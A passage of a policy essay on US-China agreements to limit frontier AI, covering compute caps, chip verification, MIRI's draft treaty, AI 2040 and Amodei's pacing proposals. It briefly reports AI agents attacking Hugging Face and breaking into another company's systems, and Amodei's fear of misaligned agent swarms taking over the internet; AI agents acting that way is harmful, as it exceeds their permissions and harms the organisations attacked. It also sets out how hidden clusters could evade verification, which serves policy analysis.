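The most important assumption is probably that both sides agree about the danger. Suppose that one of the two evenly matched states puts the harm from losing control at 3 and the other puts it at 1. The less worried state will race even if its rival pauses. Knowing this, the more worried state will race too, although it would have kept a joint pause and would gain far more from one. Raising the more worried state's estimate changes nothing until it reaches 8.9, when that state would pause alone. Raising the other state's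 estimate from 1 to 1.6 would make a joint pause possible. The best way to reach an agreement is therefore to focus on persuading whichever government is less worried. It will need evidence it can check for itself, because it has good reason to suspect a rival of exaggerating the danger to slow it down.

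## What an agreement would limit and how it could be checked

Two governments that agreed about the danger would still have to decide what to limit and how to check each other's compliance. Proposals range from sharing test methods to halting all progress towards superintelligence.

### From shared tests to a halt

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) argues that the new US-China dialogue should stay a "modest, non-negotiated exchange of technical best practices". Officials would share information about cyberattacks, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems. They would not discuss export controls, open models or Chinese access to American models. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) also argues for a modest approach, which it calls "AI safety in parallel". A leading country that agreed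 to this would share some knowledge of how to test and secure models but keep its lead.

Talks can fail even when their aims are this modest. At Geneva in 2024, the Americans sent technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy specialists who wanted an end to export controls, according to Sheehan and Singer. They think Washington should reject any deal that trades chips for safety promises.

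A ban on a particular use requires a leader to give up weapons it may not want anyway. In 1995, for instance, governments agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people before many armies had them. Such bans do not affect the leader's lead, but they can be very hard to check. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which has no inspections, and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in weapons. An inspector who could examine a drone's software might learn how to defeat the drone, and its owner could install different software after the inspector left.

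Limits on the speed of development affect the lead more directly. IFP wants the American government to use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid capability gains and prepare ways to verify them. The effect on the lead depends on whether the two countries share a speed limit or a fixed ceiling, as the table shows.

| Agreement | What the leader gives up | What happens to its lead |
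|---|---|---|
| Shared safety tests | Some knowledge of testing and security | It survives |
| Bans on particular uses | A few military options | It survives |
| The same speed limit for both | Faster progress | The gap stays about the same |
| The same ceiling for both | Progress beyond the ceiling | The follower catches up |
| A halt to superintelligence | New frontier models, perhaps for decades | It can no longer grow |

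Many proposals for checking such limits are modeled on nuclear oversight. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) obliges most states to accept its inspections. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests an equivalent of each. An International AI Agency would monitor national rules on frontier AI, and under a Secure Chips Agreement only countries that followed those rules could import advanced chips. Chips may be easier to control than nuclear equipment because only one to three companies handle many of the steps in making AI chips, while between 6 and 59 companies make each of the dual-use nuclear goods that exporting states control.

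This arrangement suits a leader because it turns export controls into a system that other countries can join by meeting published conditions. It would do less to restrain China, the leader's main rival, which makes some of its own chips and will depend less on imports as Huawei improves. The nuclear comparison also fails on the most important point, because the NPT lets five states keep nuclear weapons, whereas an AI agreement would have to bind the two most advanced countries first.

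### A draft treaty to halt superintelligence

The fullest proposal for a halt is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, believes that superintelligence built with today's methods would kill everyone. Scher and colleagues made their draft strict because they think companies are not on course to learn how to control superintelligence before they build it. The halt would last until the world could proceed safely, which might take decades.

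The draft limits training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that chips perform:

- **Above 10²⁴ FLOP**, nobody could train a new model.
- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP**, a developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would check that it used only approved methods.
- **Below 10²² FLOP**, developers could train freely.
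- **Models from before the agreement** could stay in use, but nobody could train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ by Belfield's figures, or twenty times the cap. Scher and colleagues chose a low cap partly because nobody can reliably predict, before training a model, what it will be able to do.

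Any group of connected chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be housed in a registered facility. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. They would then update the list every 90 days and announce chip transfers two weeks ahead.

The registration limit makes the training cap slow to break in secret. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in a low-precision format. If a developer gets half that speed in practice, 16 chips perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. To reach the cap they would need

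10²⁴ / (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about two years.

The same chips would reach 10²² FLOP in a week and 10²³ FLOP in about ten weeks. An unregistered cluster could therefore break the limit on retraining old models in less than three months. Anyone can download the weights of many such models, so this looks like a weak point in the draft.

A larger hidden cluster could break the main cap much sooner. The table extends the calculation, and its last column shows how easily Scher and colleagues think others could find each cluster.

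| H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Could others find the cluster? |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | Needs no registration |
| 100 | 4 months | Perhaps only with difficulty |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Yes |

A cluster of 1,000 chips could break the cap in 12 days, and intelligence agencies might not notice. But breaking the cap would not necessarily produce a dangerous system. The same cluster would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, which Belfield describes as the usual threshold for extra government scrutiny in 2024.

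The United States and China would run the agreement through a council on which each had a veto. If either suspected secret training, it could ask for a challenge inspection, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. However, the council would have to approve each inspection unanimously, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the treaty's council vote against it. Adopting the same rule would strengthen their draft.

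The penalties have a similar weakness. Each government would punish its own researchers. The council could also demand more monitoring, order a country to give up chips or call for sanctions, but the country at fault could veto any of these. That leaves force, which the draft lets each member use on its own judgement.

Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would give up useful AI and the American lead, and impose costs on industry and financial markets. Inspections might expose sensitive information, and governments might abuse their new powers. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10 percent chance of human extinction intolerable.

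They concede more about the lead than they need to. Companies could keep running the models they already had, and nobody could train new ones of that size, so the best American models might stay ahead of the best Chinese ones for years. But the United States could not pull further ahead. It would also lose most of its chip controls, because members could normally sell chips to one another, though it could still veto sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

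### How inspectors would check compliance

Inspectors would start by counting chips. The UN's *Verification of frontier AI* (2025), a brief by its scientific advisers, calls computing power one of the most promising things to verify, partly because frontier AI requires it. TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and two or three companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need, so inspectors at their factories could record each new chip and track it to a data centre.

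Chips already sold are harder to trace. Today, intelligence agencies can spot the largest data centres from their size and power use, and sales records lead to many of the others. But sales records can miss large numbers of chips, such as the hundreds of thousands that smugglers have taken to China.

Inspecting a known data centre also relies mostly on established methods. The IAEA already monitors nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. At a data centre, inspectors could count the chips, seal the cabinets and measure power, heat and network traffic. They could also require slow cables between chips. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster links than running a finished model, so chips on slow cables could serve customers but not train a large model.

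It is much harder to find out what a chip computed without exposing customers' data and trade secrets. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* and a LessWrong post, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, describe one design, which works roughly like this:

1. Devices called network taps copy the data that chips exchange with one another or with the outside world.
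2. Each tap turns the data into hashes, short codes that would no longer match if anyone altered the data. The inspector receives only the hashes, and the owner keeps the data.
3. Later, the inspector picks some of the hashes at random, and the owner must feed the matching data into a computer with no outside connection.
4. That computer repeats the declared work and reports only what both sides agreed it could reveal, such as whether the results match.

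*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps on every wire that carries information out of a cluster. Checking a random sample of the records would take less work than checking them all. If a fraction *f* of the records hide banned work and the inspector checks *n* of them, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If 1 percent of the records hid banned work, 300 checks would have about a 95 percent chance of finding some. This assumes that the taps record everything and that each check would expose a false record, which researchers still have to establish.

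Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps inside a data centre would add 0.2 to 1.5 percent to its cost. Ordinary hardware can already copy network traffic, but the taps' security and integration into a full system need more work. Chips that report on their own use are further off. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that versions able to resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop, and by late 2025 they knew of no significant progress. The draft agreement would require owners to switch off chips if inspectors could not tell what they were doing.

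Some violations would not involve registered chips, so the draft also relies on whistleblowers. It offers them confidential channels and asylum for themselves and their families, and it cancels any contract that forbids them to speak. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. A large secret project would probably need some of these people, and their colleagues might notice them leaving. Some of these whistleblower protections already exist in law, including in the EU's AI Act. But asylum only helps people who can leave their country, and a researcher at a Chinese military laboratory might not be able to.

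### What arms control could observe

Cold War arms treaties mostly limited what each side could observe. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground nuclear tests for this reason. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which began in 1969, led to a 1972 agreement that froze the number of missile launchers, because satellites could count silos and submarines. The agreement did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, which satellites could not see, and both countries kept adding more.

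A cap on training compute could have a similar effect. Large data centres are like silos, since others can find and count them, while better algorithms are like the extra warheads inside. If an agreement limited only compute, companies would have a strong reason to compete on algorithms instead.

But governments can learn to observe more. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* points to Project Vela, an American research programme that developed ways to detect nuclear explosions. The United States launched its first Vela satellites days after the test ban took effect in 1963. In 1974 the two countries agreed to cap underground tests at 150 kilotons, but they argued for years about how well instruments could measure an explosion, and the treaty took effect only in 1990. By then, under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, each country had inspectors outside the other's factories,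 where they could weigh and sometimes x-ray vehicles leaving. This suggests that research into verification can make new treaties possible but can take decades.

Recursive self-improvement would be especially hard to observe. According to Scher and colleagues, detecting the training of a new model would be much easier for inspectors than showing that an existing model was not doing dangerous research. An AI that writes code for an AI laboratory performs the same kind of calculations as one that writes code for a bank, so inspectors would need to know what the code was for to tell them apart.

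An agreement could still limit how much computing power goes into such research. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, suggests rules that would, for example, reserve 80 percent of a company's compute for customers and leave 20 percent for research. Inspectors could also look for the large training runs that usually follow a successful idea, but they would miss gains from using an existing model more cleverly.

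In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much. According to IFP, the frontier company employees who called for pacing in July 2026 already wanted the American government to prepare to pace automated AI research. So the task inspectors are least ready for may become urgent before they have learned to check training.

### Enforcement by sabotage

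Inspectors can find a violation, but someone else has to stop it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI development at Meta, describe a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. If one state tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. They might secretly corrupt a training run or, at the extreme, fire missiles at a data centre. The expectation of sabotage should deter every state from trying. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argue that the great powers are already in this position.

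Under this kind of deterrence, a country can keep its lead only while its rivals do not think that lead is about to become dominance. This is quite different from nuclear deterrence, which threatens to punish an attack that everyone would see. Here, a state has to act on a guess about what a project will become. If recursive self-improvement is hard to observe, a rival may strike a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Inspections could reduce both mistakes, so sabotage works better as a last resort within an agreement than as a substitute for one.

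Under the MIRI draft, a member with credible evidence that anyone is trying to build superintelligence could sabotage, seize or bomb the chips involved, even in a country that never signed. It would normally have to try sanctions first, explain its action in public and stop once the danger had passed. The other members promise not to retaliate. Few American presidents would treat a Chinese missile strike on Texas as lawful enforcement, whatever they had signed, and Chinese leaders would feel the same about an American strike on China. The threat might still deter small countries and private groups.

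### A slowdown that ends in 2040

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) recommends a long slowdown instead of an open-ended halt. In its scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander describes the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He wrote some of *AI 2040* and has recommended grants to organisations developing the verification technology, so he is not a neutral judge.

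Under the plan, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down existing ones and move nearly all of them into data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect. They then gradually raise a shared limit on AI capability. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI that matches the best human experts, and use it to work out how to control smarter systems. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, told Axios, in *First look* (2026), that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

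*AI 2040* assumes that each side will cheat as much as it can. It estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling implies that China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the 1.5 percent that inspectors missed would be about 30,000. Those chips could exceed MIRI's cap in under ten hours. *AI 2040* can tolerate them because the open projects keep advancing and should stay well ahead.

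That is one reason the slowdown has an end date. Another is that agreements tend to collapse. Alexander mentions the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which the United States left after about two years of operation, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, which expired in 2026.

If a deal collapsed, the world could be worse off than if it had never made one, because both countries would have spent years accumulating chips. Kokotajlo thinks a renewed race might start with 10 or even 100 times as much compute. He would therefore let each country destroy the chips the other had added since the deal, either with remote kill switches or by attacking new data centres, which would be built in third countries. The United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada, where an attack would be less likely to start a world war.

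Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* explains why people disagree about this risk. Someone who is 99 percent sure that the present race will end in extinction loses little if a failed deal speeds up the race, while someone who puts the danger at 10 percent could lose a great deal. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under his plan at about 15 percent, which is higher than the 10 percent the more optimistic person expects without it. That person would probably also expect the plan to go better than Kokotajlo does, but the plan's appeal still depends heavily on pessimism about the alternative.

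The plan deliberately gives up the American lead, because Kokotajlo wants companies in several countries to reach the frontier. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that this would probably make the deal unacceptable in Washington, even if it appealed to Beijing. Better verification cannot make the terms acceptable, because it only shows each side whether the other is keeping them. A post on the forum GreaterWrong, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, adds that the plan explains how to watch and destroy compute but has almost no procedures for making decisions. Officials would need such procedures if, for example, the Americans wanted to raise the ceiling and the Chinese did not.

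The project puts the chance of this plan or something like it at 5 to 20 percent. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He expects this to slow China too, because Chinese laboratories rely heavily on American progress.

### Secret projects, better algorithms and surveillance

The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026), a hawkish American think tank, argues that AI rules would disadvantage the United States more than China. It says Beijing has a long record of accepting the benefits of trade agreements and using its power to stop others from enforcing its obligations. Supporters of a halt or a slowdown can answer that they expect cheating and plan to rely on physical checks, whereas trade agreements rely largely on complaints after the fact. The objection still partly holds, because a secret American project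 is more likely to be exposed than a Chinese one. An American engineer who discovers a secret training run can tell a journalist or a senator, while a Chinese engineer would take a far greater risk by speaking out.

Better algorithms threaten a compute cap more than hidden chips do. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, 10²⁴ FLOP would be enough to train a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. To keep the same control over capabilities, inspectors would have to cut the registration limit from 16 H100s to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Eventually they would have to monitor ordinary computers.

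For this reason the draft bans research into more efficient training and better AI chips. Governments would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. These measures might expose a large programme, but Scher and colleagues admit that a few people with common hardware could pursue a new approach unnoticed. American law is another obstacle. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing how the hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether such secrecy violates free speech. *AI 2040* avoids most of these problems by letting research continue in the open, but its controls would then become harder to maintain each year.

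Such an agreement could also strengthen a government that already spies on its citizens. China would have an internationally approved reason to track its researchers and register its computers, and its inspectors would work inside American data centres. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the system but consider the present path worse, because it might leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. They suggest narrow legal powers and more transparency as safeguards, but a Chinese court is unlikely to enforce either against the Communist Party.

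Their comparison is convincing only if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon without an agreement. A halt would also do little for people who already live under AI-assisted repression, since every government would keep the models it has. But it could prevent far more capable AI-assisted repression, which Amodei fears more than the repression that exists now. That fear is a reason to want a democratic lead, but it is also a reason to support a halt if inspectors could tell whether China was complying.

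## Plans that seek a lead and an agreement together

The MIRI draft would stop the American lead from growing, and *AI 2040* would give it up deliberately. Others want the United States to keep its lead, slow down for safety and still reach an agreement with China. Dario Amodei has developed this position furthest, in three essays. In June 2026 he described a coalition of democracies, in September he proposed a plan for pacing AI development, and on November 30 he added principles for American law. Ben Buchanan, who advised the White House on AI, holds a simpler version. According to GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan*, he wants the United States to build a lead over China and then use it to put safety first.

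### A coalition that grows

In June Amodei proposed that democracies share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and jointly deny them to adversaries. They would use compatible safety tests, so a company could satisfy each country's regulators by doing much the same work. They would also defend one another against AI-enabled attacks and speed up the approval of medicines that AI helps design.

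To join, a country would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt civil liberties safeguards like those Amodei recommends for the United States. The coalition would begin with democracies that already share these values, then admit less natural partners willing to meet its standards. Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually join as membership becomes more attractive and staying out more disadvantageous.

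The United States does not yet meet these conditions. Its agencies can still buy personal data for bulk analysis, for example. It would be hard to hold other members to a standard that the strongest member does not meet. Amodei also does not say who would judge whether a country had complied. Adding members could also weaken the coalition's control over chips, since smugglers could send them to China through any new member.

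China could join the coalition only by giving up the AI-assisted repression that its government already practises. Cold War arms treaties required nothing like this of the Soviet Union, which could limit its missiles and remain a dictatorship. If the coalition were the only route to an agreement, safety rules for China would have to wait for political change there. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the proposal as an alliance that walls itself off from autocracies.

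The Toda Peace Institute, which favors a UN process over a club of democracies, would give the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks a central role in setting testing standards. This would make the rules fairer to countries without frontier laboratories but no easier to enforce, because the United States and China can both veto action by the UN Security Council. A coalition of democracies could adopt standards sooner, and outsiders sometimes copy them, as Chinese companies did with the Seoul commitments. Those outsiders would not be bound by the standards, so the coalition would still need a separate agreement with China on the most dangerous systems. Amodei added such an agreement to his plan in September.

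### Three steps from company offices to Beijing

In July, employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. *America First*, by mtslive, describes the idea as slowing progress so that safety research, and maybe the wider economy, can catch up. Amodei also used the phrase "pacing the frontier" for his own plan, which has three steps that companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

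The first step is **embedded evaluators**, outside experts who would work inside each frontier company and check whether it trains and deploys models as it claims to. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that they would have desks, badges, company laptops and mostly the same permissions as the company's own risk staff. *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*, by 龙, describes a CBS interview in which Amodei suggested that evaluators could also say what pace they could keep up with, which might help set a speed limit.

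Giving outside evaluators access to a laboratory barely reduces the lead, although every additional person who knows its secrets could leak them. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators, and OpenAI has promised to do the same. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that bank examiners work for the supervisor, whereas a laboratory invites and contracts its own evaluators and keeps a "narrow" power to redact what they write. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. Evaluators who find that a laboratory has broken a promise can at most publish that finding.

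Access has also been narrower than the phrase "employee-like" suggests. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, thinks the companies have done good things here but have withheld some access to protect their intellectual property.

**Democratic coordination** is the step that would slow AI development. Frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They need legal protection because, under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, an agreement between two companies to develop models more slowly can look like an agreement between two carmakers to build fewer cars. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that existing exemptions, such as the one for joint research, protect companies only partly, so they would need the government's involvement and possibly a new law. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI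 Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, notes that Amodei asked for a waiver even to discuss joint limits.

A law that applied to every company would avoid most of this problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule rather than making a deal with one another. It would also cover companies that refused to cooperate. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes Amodei calling such regulation the most effective method of pacing. He supports voluntary coordination in the meantime because legislation is slow.

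Industry support may be weaker than it looked in September. The New Indian Express reports that a plan for an industry self-regulator failed in August, after the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI called President Trump and argued that it would entrench the top three laboratories. Elon Musk, who owns SpaceXAI, endorsed Amodei's plan weeks later. Neither he nor the other chief executives who endorsed it named a rate of progress they would accept.

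**Global coordination** would proceed through the four levels that Amodei ranked by difficulty, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a limit on AI development as a whole. The lower levels would not affect the lead. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would deprive the leader of its best chance to extend the lead. Amodei models this limit on the SALT missile talks, although self-improvement is much harder to observe than missile silos. He concedes that companies could game limits on inputs such as compute. He considers a full pause unlikely because it would be very hard to verify.

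According to The Indian Express, Amodei thinks that widening the American lead over the next three to five years would create room to negotiate limits later. Yet he also worries that a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the internet within six to 12 months. If he is right about the swarm, the most dangerous years may pass before the lead is large enough for those talks. Until then, narrow agreements and American pacing would have to provide all the protection. The plan's urgency depends heavily on the six-to-12-month estimate, and Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he never explains how he reached it.

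### A waiting period for new models

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned from voluntary steps to legislation. Amodei wants a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing.

Amodei's new proposal goes further than his June proposal, which would have let the government block the release of a dangerous model. According to the summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), the new principles would require a company to assess the risks before training a frontier model or using it internally. The government could use a defined administrative process to block training and internal use as well as release. This closes a large gap, since most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI had not released.

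The speed limit is a waiting period. When Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it now waits 14 days before using it for research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days and to let a qualified agency extend it, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

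The comparison is good because a laboratory loses more by waiting as self-improvement speeds up. Suppose a new model lets a laboratory do research 20 percent faster than the old one did. A 60-day wait then loses the laboratory as much progress as it could make in ten days with the new model. If the new model doubles the speed of research, the loss is 30 days. If AI did all the research, and each model had to wait 60 days before helping to build the next, the laboratory could produce at most about six generations a year, or four with a 90-day wait. The rule would therefore hold back a laboratory whose models had begun to replace its staff, while barely affecting one whose models help only a little.

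A waiting period is also easier to check than a rate of progress. An evaluator inside the company could look through its records to see whether anyone had used the model for research before the waiting period ended. Checking a Chinese laboratory would require similar access, which Beijing has not offered. If "the frontier" means the best model in the industry, the waiting period would apply to a company that is behind only once it catches up. That would help smaller American companies, and Chinese ones too if an international version used the same definition.

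Anthropic has also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and has paused general releases of new frontier models. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. He calls six weeks "very substantial" given that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If every American company waited six weeks, the delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of such a lead. But Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, so the delay put Anthropic at a disadvantage while the American frontier kept advancing.

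Two of the essay's proposals conflict with the commercial interests of a large AI company. In passages that thezvi quotes, Amodei argues that states should be free to pass stricter rules than Congress in most areas, and that obeying the new law should not protect a company from being sued. He also asks for three bills that would tighten chip controls, which fit Anthropic's commercial interests much better.

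Mowshowitz supports most of this but doubts that the rules would constrain companies in practice. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and kept a separate policy. He expects that less willing companies would find risk reports easy to game.

He also wants Amodei to say whether Amodei would accept an indefinite pause that included everyone. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Better verification could change his mind if he objects only that a pause is infeasible, but not if he thinks it is undesirable even when China joins. In his CBS interview, he rejected a proposed ban on superintelligence because, he said, people would never get its medical benefits, which suggests that he holds the second view. That objection is much stronger against a permanent ban than against a pause of a few years.

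### Whether the United States can slow down and pull ahead

TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes Amodei as wanting to keep the lead over autocracies "as large as possible" so that democracies have room to pace AI development. He is asking the United States to slow down and extend its lead in the same few years, which can work only if China slows down more.

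The lead can be measured in months of progress at today's American speed. It has averaged about seven months since 2023, so China has been moving at roughly the same speed. If American companies slowed by a quarter and Washington still wanted a 12-month lead within three years, China would have to slow to about 61 percent of today's American speed. Over five years, slowing to 67 percent would be enough. In either case, controls would have to slow Chinese laboratories far more than they have so far.

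China might slow down anyway. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese laboratories to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. They distil American models, learn from published research, and can wait for training data to get cheaper. If American laboratories slowed down, Chinese ones would gain less from following them.

ChinaTalk takes its main figures from IFP. American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation lets Chinese laboratories recover about six and a half of those months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each halving of American compute would shorten the lead by about three and a quarter months. The table shows where the lead would settle if American laboratories gave up part of the compute they use for frontier work.

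| Compute the US keeps for frontier work | Lead if China could not copy | Lead if copying always wins back 6.5 months | Lead if copying always wins back half |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 9.75 months | 3.25 months | About 5 months |
| A quarter | 6.5 months | None | 3.25 months |

Giving up half of the compute would shrink the lead without ending it. ChinaTalk reached the same conclusion about restrictions of this kind. Giving up three quarters would be riskier, because the result would depend on how copying works. IFP calibrated its estimate of distillation with little evidence, mainly DeepSeek's experiments with R1, and none of these figures account for a Chinese laboratory that automates its own research.

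Holding back releases, by contrast, might maintain or even widen the true gap. If American companies kept each new model to themselves for an extra six months, Chinese laboratories would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it. The delay would also give testers more time. But it would do more to protect the public from misuse than to prevent loss of control, because the models would keep improving inside the companies, where recursive self-improvement would take place.

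Amodei's measures against copying also work against this effect. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defenses have cut the data distillers can collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the defenses hold, China will fall further behind, and the United States can slow down for longer without losing its lead. But if China no longer learns from American models, its progress will not slow when American progress does. The United States would then have to rely entirely on its advantage in chips.

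A lead that is large enough in theory may still not persuade anyone to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports that several people in Washington told her stricter controls would make them more comfortable with pacing. When she asked how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. She thinks people fear whatever China does well, even where it matters little at the frontier. For instance, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it cannot use that advantage for AI without more advanced chips. People also worry about researchers returning to China, although 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025.

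Congress could answer her by setting the threshold in advance. A law might require American laboratories to slow down whenever a government body such as CAISI measured their lead at more than, say, six months, and let them speed up again when it fell below that. Politicians would argue about the measurement, but they could no longer change the threshold each time China released a good model.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accuses Amodei of assuming that AI may escape human control when he writes about safety, but that it will obey its government when he writes about China. This is only partly fair, because the passage Bauschard quotes mentions both the danger that Chinese projects might lose control of their models and the danger that, if they kept control, they could dominate democracies militarily. Bauschard also warns, like Katzke and Futerman, that a very large lead could provoke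 Beijing. This objection is harder to answer because Amodei's plan sets no limit on how large the lead should grow.

### Who should set the terms

According to Hot Air, Part 2 appeared just after Anthropic had sold shares to the public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Critics on the left and the right think Amodei should not be the one to decide how fast his industry moves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but argues that the company winning that competition cannot be trusted to restrain it.

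Il Foglio describes the plan as a way of raising rivals' costs. Anthropic accepts evaluators voluntarily and then asks governments to require them of everyone, and the expense is a far greater burden for a small company than for a large one. President Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Il Foglio uses the same argument to answer him, saying that companies often ask for rules that suit them.

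The evaluators' independence is a more concrete problem. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. It adds that METR, the research group that investigated the Hugging Face attack, gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy. A co-founder of that foundation now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, and personal ties do not show that its findings are wrong. But if a government wanted people to trust the evaluators, it would choose and pay them itself.

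Calling the whole plan a cartel is an overstatement. The waiting period falls hardest on whoever is ahead, which in November meant companies like Anthropic. Amodei also refuses to trade safety rules for protection from lawsuits or state laws, which is strange behaviour for a monopolist. The New Indian Express notes that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March, and companies do not usually capture a government that is punishing them.

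Moving the decision to Congress answers Karpf's main objection. *A blueprint for a federal framework*, from Anthropic's chief rival OpenAI, also holds that democratic processes should set the pace of AI, not any one company. OpenAI has its own reason to say so, since it would not want Anthropic to set the pace.

It also raises the question of who would oversee the government. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains in Freedom Bunker that Amodei writes for pages about aligning AI but never discusses aligning the officials who could switch it off. Amodei did ask for safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions in his June essay. But the power to stop a company from training a model is much greater than the power to delay a release, and a president could use it to punish a laboratory that refused to help the military. The safeguards would therefore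 have to be stronger than those he outlined.

The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) argues that an international body would import foreign limits on what AI may say. Congress could address this concern by keeping speech out of any agreement, since none of Amodei's four levels requires rules about speech. The article also notes that OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 in 2019, when Amodei was its research director, over fears that now look exaggerated. That false alarm is a fair reason to ask for evidence of danger, and in 2026 there was some, because AI agents had broken into another company's systems.

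### How Washington and Beijing responded

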